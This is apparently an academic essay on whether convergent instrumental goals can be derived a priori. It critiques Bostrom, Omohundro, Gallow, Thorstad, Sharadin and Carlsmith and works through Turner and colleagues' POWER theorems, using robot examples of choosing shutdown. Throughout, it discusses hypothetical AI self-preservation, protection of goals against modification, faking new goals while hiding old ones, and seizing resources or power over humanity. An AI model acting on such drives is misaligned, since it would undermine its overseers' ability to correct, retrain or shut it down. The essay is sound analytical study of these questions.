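# Can convergent instrumental goals be derived a priori?

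## What it would mean to derive an agent's instrumental goals

Instrumental convergence is the claim that a wide range of final goals give an agent reason to pursue the same instrumental goals. A final goal is something an agent values for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it pursues because it helps achieve a final goal. For example, a person might buy a ticket only because they want to see a play. The usual candidates for convergent instrumental goals are continuing to exist and acquiring resources, since an agent can do little towards any end if it no longer exists or has nothing to work with.

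The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave the thesis its best-known wording, four years after the AI researcher Steve Omohundro had published a similar list of "basic drives". Bostrom wrote that certain things would raise an agent's chances of success "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", and he inferred that many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. He wanted a way to predict what superintelligent machines would do. We could predict a machine's behaviour from the goal its designers managed to build in or, if it is a copy of a human mind, from the human motives it may have kept. Convergence would be a third way, and it would require much less knowledge. Bostrom thought we might predict some of a machine's behaviour "even if we know virtually nothing" about its final goals. The prediction covers which means the agent will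 pursue, but not how it will pursue them.

That is a strong claim to make without observing any agent. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence*, a decision-theoretic study of Bostrom's thesis, finds some truth in the thesis but doubts that anyone can easily identify the dangers of AI "from the armchair". To judge who is right, we need to know what an armchair derivation would involve.

### A rule of choice, a goal and an environment

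Suppose a delivery robot has to carry a parcel across a building site. The direct route runs through a flooded underpass where robots often stall. The robot delivers the parcel with probability 0.9 if it avoids the underpass and 0.5 if it drives through it.

These two probabilities are a model of the environment, and by themselves they imply nothing about what the robot will do. A derivation also needs a goal. The usual way to write one down is a utility function, which gives each outcome a number that represents how strongly the agent prefers it; here, 1 if the parcel arrives and 0 if it does not. And it needs a rule of choice that connects the goal to an action. An expected utility maximiser multiplies the utility of each outcome by its probability, adds up the results for each option, and takes the option with the highest total:

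- avoid the underpass: 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9
- drive through it: 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5

So the robot avoids the underpass, although its utility function contains no term for its own safety. Avoiding the hazard follows from the task, and believers in convergence expect the same pattern on a larger scale.

Changing any of the three inputs can change the result. A robot with the same goal and map but the rule "always take the shorter path" drives into the water. A robot whose task is to measure the water's depth chooses the flooded underpass. If somebody pumps the underpass dry and both routes succeed nine times in ten, the original robot has no reason to prefer either.

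Tarsney (2025) argues in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* that the rule of choice does not add a goal of its own. He reasons that one can maximise expected utility with any ranking of outcomes, so the rule is an assumption about what it means to be instrumentally rational, though he grants that it is a substantive one. The rule can also be incomplete, because expected utility theorists disagree about how a rational agent chooses when a decision unfolds in stages. On one view, the agent predicts what its later self will do and plans around that. On another, it picks the best overall plan and sticks to it. Gallow describes a case in which two agents both want only paperclips and face the same choice. The agent that plans around its later self gives up 90 paperclips at the first stage, while the agent that sticks to a plan keeps them.

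Many theorems about convergence model the environment as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP consists of a set of states (at the depot, in the underpass, on the detour, delivered, stalled), the actions open to the agent in each state, the probability that a given action leads from one state to another, and a reward for each state. The next state depends only on the current state and action, so how the robot reached the underpass doesn't affect what happens there. A policy assigns an action to each state.

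Because an MDP can run on forever, the agent normally maximises a discounted sum of rewards,

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps and γ, the discount rate, lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99 a reward ten steps away keeps about 90 per cent of its weight; at γ = 0.9 it keeps about 35 per cent. Tarsney works with finite decision trees instead. There the agent passes through a series of choices and chance events to a final outcome, and utility attaches to that outcome alone, with no rewards on the way.

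Discounting alone can make the robot choose the hazardous underpass. If it receives a single reward of 1 on delivery, and the detour takes k steps longer than the underpass, the detour is better only if 0.9 × γᵏ is greater than 0.5. With γ = 0.99, the robot accepts up to 58 extra steps. With γ = 0.9, it accepts up to five and takes the underpass if the detour adds six. A deadline has the same effect more abruptly. If the parcel is medicine needed within ten minutes and the detour takes fifteen, the detour guarantees failure, while the underpass offers an even chance of success. In a similar example from Gallow, a machine whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible has no use for more resources or a better mind, because getting them would delay the milk.

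### In what sense "a priori"

Philosophers call a claim a priori if one can know it without relying on experience. That 0.9 is greater than 0.5 is a priori, and so is the conditional "if the robot maximises expected utility, has this utility function and faces these odds, it avoids the underpass". But we need experience to know the odds, which came from counting stalled robots, and to know whether a particular robot's software maximises expected utility, or anything else.

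Economists have argued this way about people for two centuries. Mill's example in *Essays on Some Unsettled Questions of Political Economy* was growing corn, which depends on many laws of matter, such as the properties of soil and seed, and on one law of mind, that people desire subsistence and therefore will the means necessary to get it. One can work out what people will do from an assumed aim and known physical facts. Mill compared the assumption to the geometer's definition of a line as having length but no breadth, which is arbitrary but has many consequences. By the a priori method he meant "reasoning from an assumed hypothesis". *John Stuart Mill's Method In Principle and Practice* (Hollander and Peart, 2009) starts from this phrase, but argues that checking the results against the facts was nonetheless a key part of his method, both in principle and in practice.

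An a priori derivation of instrumental goals deduces an agent's behaviour from a rule of choice, a goal or distribution of goals, and a model of the environment, without observing the agent. A correct proof permanently establishes that the behaviour follows from these assumptions, but whether they fit a given machine is an empirical question. Much of the dispute about convergence theorems is about this fit. Tarsney, for instance, accepts that the earlier theorems are valuable, but argues that they assume too much about agents' goals (a discounted sum of rewards) and the situations agents face to give more than limited support to a thesis about a wide range of goals and situations.

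It does not seem possible to do without such assumptions altogether. Gallow comes close with goals, since he assumes nothing about which desires the agent has and spreads his probabilities over all of them. But for several of his results he still has to stipulate the decision the agent faces, because he knows of no natural way to spread probabilities over all possible decisions.

### Necessary means and helpful means

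An argument in Kant's *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* seems to derive instrumental goals without utilities or probabilities. Kant held that whoever wills an end also wills the indispensable means to it that are in their power, so far as reason governs their actions. He called this proposition analytic, meaning true by virtue of its concepts, because to will something as the effect of my own action is already to think of myself as acting to bring it about.

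Kant treated the question of which means are necessary as a separate one. His example is bisecting a line. Mathematics teaches that one must draw two arcs from the line's endpoints to divide it exactly, and this is not contained in the idea of wanting the line divided. Once I know it, though, I cannot fully will the division and refuse to draw the arcs. So even here, the conclusion about what an agent will do rests partly on knowledge of how the world (or geometry) works.

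The proposition covers only indispensable means. The robot gets through the underpass half the time, so avoiding it is not indispensable, and Kant's principle gives the robot no reason to take the detour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) makes the same point with a trip to Alaska. Someone who intends to go, and believes they could get there by air or by sea, can coherently refuse to fly, perhaps because the ship is cheaper. If the ship stops running, they can no longer coherently intend the trip and refuse the flight. Most of the supposedly convergent goals seem dispensable, as the flight is while the ship still runs. An agent can often do its job without acquiring more resources, and its goal can be achieved after it is gone if somebody else finishes the work.

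Kant did discuss means that merely help, but he ranked them lower. He thought that everyone wants to be happy but nobody can say definitely what happiness consists in. Wealth may bring envy, and a long life may be a long misery. Kant concluded that we can therefore give only advice rather than commands, such as advice about diet, frugality, politeness and restraint, which experience shows to promote welfare on average.

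Kant also described something close to the modern thesis. Parents do not know what ends their children will take up, so they have them learn many things that could serve all kinds of ends. This is a sensible policy when goals are unknown, but Kant reported it as a habit of parents and gave no proof that the skills would prove useful. He also complained that parents commonly neglect to teach children to judge which ends are worth having.

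Expected utility theory extends Kant's principle from necessary means to ones that are merely helpful. It weighs the detour's benefit, a gain of 0.4 in the probability of delivery, against what the robot loses by taking it. If the detour uses battery charge worth 0.3 on the same scale, the robot still takes it; if the charge is worth 0.5, it does not. But this calculation requires the probabilities and the size of the loss, whereas Kant's principle requires only the end and the fact that the means is indispensable. What counts as a loss also depends on what the agent wants, which is a problem for predicting behaviour without knowing the goal.

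### One goal, every goal, most goals, real systems

The claim that instrumental goals follow from final goals can be about one goal in one environment, every goal, most goals, or the AI systems that people build. The claim about most goals is weaker than the claim about every goal, which implies it.

For one goal in one environment it can be a matter of arithmetic, as with the robot. Nobody disputes that there are such cases.

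The claim is false if it is meant to hold for every goal, except in decisions where some option is no better than its rivals on any goal. Gallow proves that whenever two acts differ in their expected consequences, infinitely many possible desires favour each act. Suppose outcome x has probability p(x) if the agent performs act A and q(x) if it performs act B, and the agent's utility for each outcome is p(x) − q(x). Its expected utility for A then exceeds its expected utility for B by the sum of (p(x) − q(x))² over all outcomes, which is greater than zero if the probabilities differ anywhere. An agent with the sign of every utility reversed prefers B. Small changes to the utilities leave either preference in place, so there are infinitely many such agents on each side. In the robot example, reversing the utilities gives a robot that would rather the parcel did not arrive, so it heads for the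 underpass. As Gallow notes, this result does not refute Bostrom, who claimed only that agents are likely to pursue the convergent means.

The claim about most goals is therefore the one that theorists try to prove. Stating it precisely requires a way of weighting possible goals, which is contested, and a threshold for how likely an agent must be to pursue the means in question. Tarsney paraphrases the informal idea as saying that an agent with randomly generated goals is more likely than not to pursue them. Gallow requires only a probability above 1/n, where n is the number of available acts. Suppose a random agent is an expected utility maximiser whose utility function comes from a distribution that favours no outcome in advance. If it has four options and takes one of them 30 per cent of the time, that option is convergent by Gallow's standard but not by the stricter one. Proving that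 an option meets Gallow's standard is therefore not enough to predict that the agent will take it.

A claim about most goals does not automatically carry over to the AI systems people build. Such a system may have several goals at once, and *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) points out that self-preservation does not necessarily serve the whole set just because it serves one of them. Suppose the delivery robot also aims to stay off a neighbour's garden, and the detour crosses that garden. The detour still raises the chance of delivery, but the robot may refuse it, depending on how much weight each goal has. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) makes this objection to the whole line of argument, and adds that it may not be obvious that artificial agents have and optimise goals at all.

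Developers also do not pick goals at random. Gallow thinks this is a fair worry, though he sets it aside to test Bostrom's thesis on its own terms. In his view, a system trained for a particular task is more likely to end up wanting to perform that task than to have any of the countless other desires it might have had. We can conclude little about such a system from a result about most possible goals until somebody shows that the result holds for the goals that training tends to produce.

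## The informal argument and the step from useful to pursued

### Power and primary goods

Claims about what everyone has reason to want are much older than AI. In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes defined a person's power as their "present means to obtain some future apparent good". On this definition, anyone who wants something in the future has a use for power. It does not follow that people will keep trying to get more, and Hobbes argued for that separately. He thought people seek power after power until they die, and not only out of greed. Even someone who would be content with a moderate amount has to acquire more, he argued, to be sure of keeping what they have. This argument depends on the presence of rivals. A hermit with a good well and no neighbours has power in Hobbes's sense, but the argument gives him no reason to seek more.

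John Rawls also relied on a list of generally useful things in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), where he asked which principles of justice people would choose if they knew neither their place in society nor their own idea of a good life. They couldn't bargain for what they wanted without knowing what it was, so Rawls assumed they would want "primary goods", which a rational person wants whatever else they want. These are rights, liberties, opportunities, income, wealth and the social bases of self-respect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* counts income and wealth among the "all-purpose means" that people need to pursue their interests.

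Rawls's choosers are in much the same position as someone trying to predict an AI without knowing its final goal. But they are only deciding how society will share out the goods, so the thought experiment is about what is good to have, not whether it is worth the effort of getting.

Adina Schwartz (1973), in *Moral neutrality and primary goods*, objected that primary goods do not serve all conceptions of the good equally. Suppose one person wants to build a business empire and another wants to live simply among people who own things in common. A larger income helps the first a great deal but may do nothing for the second, whose neighbours may lose interest in sharing if everybody's income rises. Rawls argued, in partial answer, that people lose nothing by asking for a larger share because nobody has to accept one. That holds only if people can refuse without loss and other people's shares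 don't affect their way of life. Primary goods could still be of some use to most people. But people will make very different sacrifices for a good that helps some of them a lot and others hardly at all, which makes it harder to predict what a stranger will do to get it.

Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, lists several other philosophers who reasoned this way and observes that they all reached cheerful conclusions. On one common reading of Kant, for instance, everyone has reason to want a world in which people sometimes help one another, because any agent with limited powers will at some point need help. Bostrom's conclusion is much darker. He allows that a machine might promote human welfare as long as that is the best way to calculate more digits of pi, but he expects it to stop as soon as destroying humanity would yield more digits.

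### Omohundro's drives

Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, claimed that certain drives will appear in sufficiently advanced AI systems "of any design", and derived them in sequence. A system that seeks a goal will try to improve itself, which requires a model of how it works. A system that improves itself will clarify its goals, represent them as a utility function and try to act roughly like the rational agent of economic theory. Almost all such systems will then protect the utility function from modification. They will also prevent corruption of whatever measures their utility, as a chess robot might guard the counter that records its wins. Finally, they will try to avoid harm to themselves, acquire resources and use them efficiently.

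Omohundro tried to derive expected utility maximisation from the premise that the system improves itself, whereas many later theorists assume it. If a system cannot rewrite itself, or gets better at its task without making its goals consistent, the later steps of his argument need some other support.

*Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), a restatement from Omohundro's company, Self-Aware Systems, applies the argument to a chess robot. The robot needs computing power to run its algorithms, and it would benefit from money to buy chess books and hire tutors. The paper concludes that the robot will "therefore" develop subgoals to acquire more of both, but no intermediate step explains why a robot that would benefit from money will try to get it.

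Omohundro thought the drives could be avoided. By a drive he meant a tendency that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted", so designers might remove it, and he also discussed exceptional systems that would want to modify their own utility functions. His list of drives also changed. In *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence* (2007) he had named four, including creativity. Bostrom dislikes the word "drive" because it suggests a psychological urge. He points out that filing a tax return is a fairly convergent instrumental goal for people in modern societies, but we would not normally say that anyone has a drive to do it.

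### Bostrom's five goals

Bostrom's argument for **self-preservation** starts from a final goal that extends some way into the future. If the agent still exists then, it can often make success more likely, so it has a reason to survive even if it places no value on its own survival. Bostrom qualifies this for software, which can switch bodies and make exact copies of itself. A program may not care whether a particular copy survives, as long as something with the same goal continues to exist. Self-Aware Systems also treats copies as protection, but expects each system to want to preserve itself anyway, because it is more certain of its own commitment to its goal than of anyone else's. This reason is only as strong as the agent's doubts about its copies. If the agent is sure that a copy would do just as well, and that two could achieve no more than one, its own destruction would not make its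 goal less likely to be achieved.

The argument for **goal-content integrity**, Bostrom's term for keeping one's final goals, is similar. An agent is more likely to work towards its present goals in future if it still has them, so it has a reason to prevent changes to them. Bostrom considers this in a sense more fundamental than survival. But he also lists situations in which an agent may deliberately change its final goals. It may need the trust of partners who can see its goals, and so adopt keeping its promises as a final goal. Other agents may have preferences about its goals that it wants to satisfy or frustrate. It may have a final goal about its own goals, like a person who wants to become someone moved by compassion. Part of its utility function may take up so much storage, and be so unlikely ever to affect a decision, that the agent does better to delete it.

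John Danaher, in an essay for the IEET, a technology-ethics institute, doubts that an agent would change its final goals to win partners. He thinks it would keep its old goals hidden and pretend to have new ones. That seems right if others can only guess at the agent's goals. But Bostrom imagines partners who can verify the change, and the pretense would not fool them. Danaher also points out that if agents can alter their final goals this easily, Bostrom's assumption elsewhere that those goals will be stable and overwhelming is weaker.

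Bostrom expects many agents to seek **cognitive enhancement**, since better reasoning leads to better decisions, but he qualifies this heavily. An agent with reliable expert advisers may have little need for its own intelligence. Learning takes time and storage, and some goals involve not knowing something. Even incoherent beliefs may do little harm. A bookmaker can offer someone whose probabilities don't add up a set of bets that each look favourable but together guarantee a loss, though this gives a person who never bets little reason to fix their beliefs. Bostrom notes that the value of information is never negative in formal models. But information that will never change a decision is worth nothing. His animal example is the sea squirt larva, which swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself there for life and digests part of its own brain. By contrast, an agent with fairly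 unbounded goals and a chance of becoming the first superintelligence would value enhancement very highly, because it might then be able to shape the whole future.

**Better technology** lets an agent turn the same inputs into more of what it values. The agent has to weigh this benefit against the resources and effort needed to obtain the technology, learn to use it and fit it in with what it already has. Whether a technology is an improvement also depends on whose goals we have in mind. Bostrom gives the example of handloom weavers, who may have had good instrumental reasons to oppose mechanised looms. The looms made textile production more efficient, but the weavers expected them to make their skills obsolete. Even a "singleton", a superintelligence with no serious rivals, might leave a technology undeveloped. It might foresee no use for the technology, discount the future too steeply to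 invest, or worry about what would happen to a dangerous invention if the singleton's rule broke down.

The argument for **resource acquisition** depends most heavily on future technology. With mature technology, Bostrom says, an agent could turn matter and energy to almost any purpose, including faster computers, backup systems and defences. It could also acquire them with little effort by building a single self-replicating probe, whose descendants would gradually colonise much of the observable universe. So even an agent that cared only about its home planet would have reason to gather resources elsewhere and use them to plan better and guard the planet.

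Bostrom extends this to an agent whose final goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use extra resources to check repeatedly that there were 32 and that they met the specifications, becoming slightly more certain each time. It would keep checking as long as it had no better option and could use the resources without giving up anything it cared about. An agent without an easy way to expand may not find it worthwhile, and one that starts late may find that competitors have already taken everything. Bostrom admits that we do not fully understand how uncertainty about powerful rivals would change these reasons to expand.

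### From useful to pursued

Gallow and Thorstad both reject Bostrom's inference that, because these things would help with many goals, many agents will pursue them.

Gallow says that being a billionaire might help him pursue his ends, but that he is not at all likely to try to become one, because he doesn't value the wealth more than the time it would take to get it, and he might fail anyway. His milk-delivery machine has a similar reason not to stop on the way to the shop to improve its mind.

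Something can be useful to an agent without being worth pursuing. Suppose a delivery robot has a 0.9 chance of delivering its parcel, and a spare battery would be useful because it would raise that chance to 0.99. The battery is on the far side of some scaffolding, where the robot gets stuck for good one time in five. If the robot goes for the battery, its chance of delivering the parcel falls to 0.8 × 0.99, or about 0.79, so it should leave the battery where it is. Fetching the battery makes sense only if the robot's chance of getting back is more than about 91 per cent.

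That robot has only one goal, whereas Thorstad's objection concerns agents that care about several things. He has no doubt that money would serve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because doing so would damage other things he values, namely other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. The robot, by contrast, leaves the battery because fetching it would hurt the goal that the battery serves.

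A defender of convergence could reply that Thorstad is using "goal" too narrowly. If we put everything he cares about into one utility function, robbing the bank doesn't raise his expected utility, so it isn't useful to him overall. I think this reply is correct, but it doesn't justify the step from useful to pursued. Bostrom's examples of final goals, such as counting grains of sand, are single projects. We can infer that an agent will do what helps a single project only if the agent cares about nothing else that doing so would affect.

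Gallow traces some of the confusion to the phrase "will be incentivised". When people say that a superintelligence will be incentivised to get something, they may mean either that the superintelligence would benefit from having it or that pursuing it would be rational. The claim about benefit is easier to defend, but only the claim about pursuit is a prediction. Thorstad quotes several recent statements of the convergence thesis that mention only usefulness, and someone could accept the thesis in that form and still expect no AI ever to seek power.

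Thorstad adds that to predict a catastrophe, we would have to know how much power agents will pursue. Most people work for money, far fewer would rob a bank for it, and hardly anyone seeks control of the world. He thinks this is partly because most people find world domination rather unappealing, and not only because they expect to fail. An AI that went that far would have to find the permanent disempowerment of humanity acceptable. It might give far too little weight to the harm, or it might value some other goal so strongly that achievable progress on it outweighed the harm. Thorstad argues that showing that an AI will be misaligned, meaning that it has goals people find undesirable, is not enough to predict a catastrophe, because an AI that valued people drinking green tea slightly too much would also be misaligned.

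### Power by definition, and falling costs

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith holds in his 2021 report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* that power is useful for achieving one's objectives almost by definition. In Thorstad's summary of the wider argument, Carlsmith expects that by 2070 people will be able to build powerful AI agents and will have strong incentives to do so. He also expects that aligned agents will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy. He argues that some of the misaligned agents will seek power over humans, and that this power-seeking will grow until humanity has lost all control, which would be an existential catastrophe. Convergence is a reason to expect power-seeking. It is also a reason to think alignment is difficult, because it is hard to find a useful goal that power would not help achieve.

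Gallow agrees that power is always useful if it is defined as the ability to pursue one's ends effectively without incurring costs. But cost-free birthday candles are useful in the same way, he says, and we don't conclude that superintelligent machines will seek them. What counts as power in this sense also depends on the agent's ends, so if we don't know what a machine wants, we don't know what power would be for it, or whether its gain would be humanity's loss. Hobbes's definition has the same limitation, which is why he needed the further premise about insecurity. Some theorists instead define power as having more options, but then more power is not obviously better. Gallow notes that choosing from more options takes longer, and that having more options than other people can make them resentful.

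Carlsmith could fairly reply that his argument requires only that some misaligned systems seek power, whereas Thorstad asks for an argument about a wide range of agents. A few such systems might do terrible damage. But showing that there will be a few requires a claim about the goals developers will actually give their systems or train into them, and the argument then no longer rests on what would be useful for nearly any goal.

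Another reply is that we don't pursue some useful things because we are not very capable. A superintelligence could get resources, technology and a better mind with far fewer drawbacks than we can, so it would be more willing to pursue them. Gallow has heard this in conversation, and Bostrom's self-replicating probe is a version of it. Gallow answers that a drawback is something the agent does not want, so anyone who assumes that the drawbacks are small is assuming something about the agent's desires. Someone who thinks that an intelligent agent could want anything at all cannot justify that assumption.

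Greater ability does reduce some things whatever the agent wants, such as the time a task takes or the risk of botching it. A better robot gets stuck in the scaffolding less often. However, ability also improves the alternatives. Suppose an upgraded robot gets back with the battery 97 times in 100, but the same upgrade raises its chance of delivering the parcel without the battery to 0.97. If it sets out to fetch the battery first, its chance of delivering the parcel is 0.97 × 0.99, or about 0.96, so it should still go without. Ability also leaves some losses unchanged. An agent that wants a forest to stay standing loses just as much if it fells the trees in a minute as if it takes a year.

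The agent with 32 paperclips keeps gathering resources because it is indifferent to everything it uses up. If it cared even slightly about something the expansion would destroy, it might stop early, since each further check adds less certainty than the one before. If it cared about something the expansion would create, it would have another reason to continue. Bostrom himself states the condition of indifference, but caring only about paperclips is a very specific set of desires, and we cannot assume it if we know nothing about what the agent wants.

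### What it is to promote a goal

Bostrom says that certain things would increase an agent's chances of success, and Sharadin asks what baseline he is comparing those chances with. Almost everyone agrees that an agent has an instrumental reason to do something if doing it promotes one of its goals. So to show that nearly any superintelligence has a reason to acquire extreme levels of resources, one must show that doing so promotes nearly any goal. Sharadin argues that this is much harder to show once we define "promotes" precisely.

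We cannot tell whether an act promotes a goal by comparing it with doing nothing, because doing nothing would then never count as promoting a goal. Yet a job applicant who is certain to get the post unless he pesters the committee promotes his goal by keeping quiet. Comparing an act with not performing it fails as well. Suppose the applicant could secure the job by writing to either the head of department or the dean, and would write to the dean if he did not write to the head. Writing to the head makes no difference to his chances, so it would not count as promoting his goal, although it guarantees that he gets the job.

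One might instead ask whether the act raises the chance of success above what it was just beforehand. Sharadin imagines an academic who will publish regularly with probability 0.88, sporadically with probability 0.1 and never with probability 0.02. His chances of tenure in these cases are 0.95, 0.75 and 0.001 respectively, or about 0.91 overall. Publishing sporadically lowers his chance from 0.91 to 0.75, so by this test it works against his goal, even though it makes tenure far more likely than publishing nothing would.

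Sharadin's solution is to always name the alternative. Doing A rather than B promotes a goal if the goal is more likely to be achieved given A than given B. In his example, a man called Brett is more likely to get almost anything he wants by cooking and eating people than by eating poison. This gives us no reason to fear Brett unless he is likely to face that choice.

Sharadin thinks the argument about resources has the same weakness. Almost any goal is better served by acquiring extreme levels of resources than by acquiring none, but that is dangerous only if an agent has to choose between the two. He suggests that we could keep agents from facing that choice by giving each of them a basic income. He denies the more worrying claim that almost any goal is better served by extreme levels of resources than by moderate ones. Someone who wants to buy a stick of gum at the corner store right now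 is just as likely to succeed with one dollar as with a million, and someone who wants to be middle class would defeat that goal by acquiring a fortune.

Sharadin is right that we cannot assess the claim without knowing the alternatives. But we can repair it without a theory of promotion by asking whether acquiring extreme levels of resources would be an expected utility maximiser's best option. Brett's choice and the choice between everything and nothing are then special cases, and the answer depends on whether the agent would do better with a moderate amount.

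The gum example is less decisive on that point than it looks. A dollar can fall down a drain, and the price of gum may have gone up, so having a million dollars makes the purchase very slightly more likely. Bostrom's paperclip-maker acts on such tiny improvements. The gum buyer wants his gum now, so he doesn't make a fortune first. Without that deadline and the other drawbacks of getting more money, even a modest goal could give him a reason to get it, though an extremely weak one. Sharadin sets aside the strength of such reasons here, but he suspects that they are usually very weak. They could still do harm in a maximiser, which will act on even the weakest reason if it has no reason against doing so.

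Sharadin also considers the view that an act promotes a goal if it makes the world match the goal more closely. An agent that wants to count all the sand on a beach gets closer to its goal with every grain it counts, but not by acquiring a power station, unless the goal itself involves power stations. This seems to me a poor test of convergence, because it would rule out many ordinary means. Buying a theatre ticket makes it more likely that you will see the play, but doesn't in itself bring the world closer to one in which you have seen it. Sharadin accepts that we can bring probability back in, but then we have to name the alternatives again.

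Many of Bostrom's examples are goals that an agent can never finish, such as calculating the decimals of pi, and more resources do seem to always help with these. Sharadin replies that, even then, Bostrom would have to show that superintelligent agents are likely to have such goals. He also says that an agent that would do better with extreme resources may not do better by pursuing them, since the attempt is harder than a modest one and can fail in worse ways. A machine that tried to seize the world's power stations to calculate more digits of pi might lose the one data centre it had. This risk would deter a machine with poor odds, but not one that was almost certain to succeed.

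## Theorems about options and power in Markov decision processes

An action can be useful for most goals but not worth taking once delay, risk and the agent's other concerns are considered. A proof that it is the best available action for most goals would therefore be more informative. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) looked for such a proof in Markov decision processes in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. The paper, finalized in 2021, focuses on how many different futures an agent can still bring about after it acts, rather than on Bostrom's list.

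### Options without rewards

Suppose a robot can either shut down permanently or walk into a hall. Three doors lead out of the hall, to rooms A, B and C, and each door locks behind the robot for good. The six states are the start, shutdown, the hall and the three rooms. We want to predict what the robot will do without knowing which states it prefers.

Turner and colleagues describe each policy by how much time the agent spends in each state, counting a visit t steps from now as γᵗ. They call this a visit distribution. If the robot shuts down at once, its visit distribution is:

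- start: 1
- shutdown: γ + γ² + γ³ + … = γ/(1 − γ)

If it goes to room A, its visit distribution is:

- start: 1
- hall: γ
- room A: γ² + γ³ + γ⁴ + … = γ²/(1 − γ)

The value of a policy is the sum of these numbers, each multiplied by the reward for its state. The visit distributions do not depend on the rewards, so the set available from a state covers everything the agent can do from there, whatever its goal. The robot has four visit distributions available at the start, three in the hall and one after it has shut down.

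An agent that could stay in either of two places could also alternate between them forever, but no reward function makes alternating strictly better than every other option. Turner and colleagues call such visit distributions dominated, and can ignore them in their theorems.

### POWER

Turner and colleagues take power to be the ability to achieve a range of goals. In an MDP, the optimal value V*(s, γ) is the largest discounted sum of rewards the agent can expect from state s, so averaging it over many reward functions gives a rough measure of power. They make two corrections. They subtract R(s), the reward for the present state, because the agent is already there and can do nothing about it. They also rescale the result so that it does not grow without limit as γ approaches 1:

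POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Suppose the reward for each state is an independent random number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The highest of n such numbers is n/(n + 1) on average. After shutdown the robot has only one future, so its POWER is 1/2. In the hall it can choose the best of three rooms, so its POWER is 3/4. At the start, if γ is near 1, it can choose the best of four permanent states, and its POWER is about 4/5.

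A patient agent gains or loses little POWER by taking a step it can easily undo. If each of two states leads to the other in one step, and all rewards lie between 0 and 1, their POWER differs by at most 1 − γ, which is 0.01 when γ is 0.99. In the example, the locked doors matter because the robot cannot go back.

The POWER of a state is not the probability that an agent will go there, but in this example we can work that out too. Writing the name of a state for its reward, the robot prefers the hall if

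(1 − γ) × hall + γ × best room > shutdown

The shutdown reward is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, so the probability that it falls below the left-hand side is simply the average of the left-hand side:

(1 − γ) × 1/2 + γ × 3/4 = 1/2 + γ/4

When γ is near 1, the robot stays on with probability 3/4, because shutdown is the best of the four permanent states only one time in four. When γ is near 0, the probability falls to 1/2, because only the next state counts and shutdown is as likely as the hall to have the higher reward. Adding rooms would make a patient robot more likely to stay on (with probability 0.9 if there were nine rooms), but would not affect a robot that looks only one step ahead.

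### What "most" means

These figures depend on the distribution of rewards. If we are certain that the robot gets 1 for being shut down and 0 for everything else, shutdown has a POWER of 1 and the hall has 0. So nobody could prove that the hall has more POWER under every distribution. Turner and colleagues instead make a claim about permutations, which swap the rewards attached to different states.

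Suppose the reward function pays 1 for shutdown and nothing elsewhere. We can move that reward to any of the six states. The robot shuts down if the reward is on shutdown, and goes to the hall if the reward is in the hall or one of the three rooms. If the reward is on the start, the robot is indifferent, since it cannot return there. The robot therefore prefers the hall for four of the six placements and shutdown for one.

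We can permute a probability distribution over reward functions in the same way. Turner and colleagues say that an inequality holds for most distributions if, for every starting distribution, at least as many of its permutations strictly satisfy the inequality as strictly satisfy its reverse. This is weaker than the word "most" suggests, because the condition also holds when the permutations split evenly or when the two sides are equal in every permutation.

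In another respect, the claim is very strong, because it covers every starting distribution, including one that puts all its weight on a single reward function. Whichever distribution someone chooses in place of uniform rewards, at least as many of its permutations strictly satisfy the inequality as reverse it. They can object only to counting each permutation equally, and Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some permutations may be more likely than others in practice. If rewards are independent and come from the same distribution in every state, permuting them leaves the overall distribution unchanged. There is then only one distribution to count, so the inequality holds outright, at least in its weak form.

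### The theorems and their conditions

The theorems compare sets of options. One set contains a copy of another if swapping the labels of some pairs of states turns every visit distribution in the second set into a member of the first. For instance, a fork leading to three permanent rooms contains a copy of a fork leading to two.

The theorem about states is that if the visit distributions available from state s contain a copy of the undominated ones available from s′, then at every discount rate s has at least as much POWER as s′ for most reward distributions. The proof takes any reward distribution that gives s′ more POWER than s and swaps the labels, which produces one that gives s more. Different reward distributions stay different after the swap, so those that favour s′ cannot outnumber those that favour s.

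A similar theorem compares two actions, a and a′, at the same state. Suppose the visit distributions that begin with a contain a copy of those that begin with a′. Then, for most distributions:

- a leads to at least as much POWER as a′, provided that the agent cannot return to the present state after taking a′;
- a is at least as likely as a′ to be optimal, provided that the agent can reach the states beyond a and a′ only by taking one of those actions (or an equivalent one) at the present state.

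Both results hold at every discount rate. If *a* also offers an undominated option that the copy leaves out, then *a* wins the vote rather than tying for at least one starting distribution.

The requirement of a copy is hard to satisfy. The robot can shut down in one step but needs two to reach a room. Swapping labels cannot turn "shutdown from the next step onwards" into "one step in the hall, then a room forever", so the theorem about actions does not apply to this choice when γ is strictly between 0 and 1, even though the hall leads to three permanent states and shutdown is only one.

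Shutting down can be optimal under more reward assignments than entering the hall. Suppose γ is 0.5 and the rewards 0, −1, −10, −100, −1,000 and −10,000 are distributed among the six states. There are 720 ways to do this. Shutting down is optimal in 396 of them and entering the hall in 324. The rewards are so widely spaced that the robot does better to shut down whenever shutdown has a higher reward than at least one of the hall and the best room. To reach a room, the robot must also take the hall's reward, and the choice of three rooms does not fully make up for that.

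The theorem applies again if shutdown takes two steps, with a powering-down state in between. Swapping that state with the hall, and shutdown with room A, gives the required copy. Going to the hall can then no longer lose the vote, however extreme the rewards. Thorstad restates both theorems but overlooks the need for such a copy. He concludes that in a similar environment most reward functions favour entering a room over immediate shutdown at every discount rate below 1, but this does not follow.

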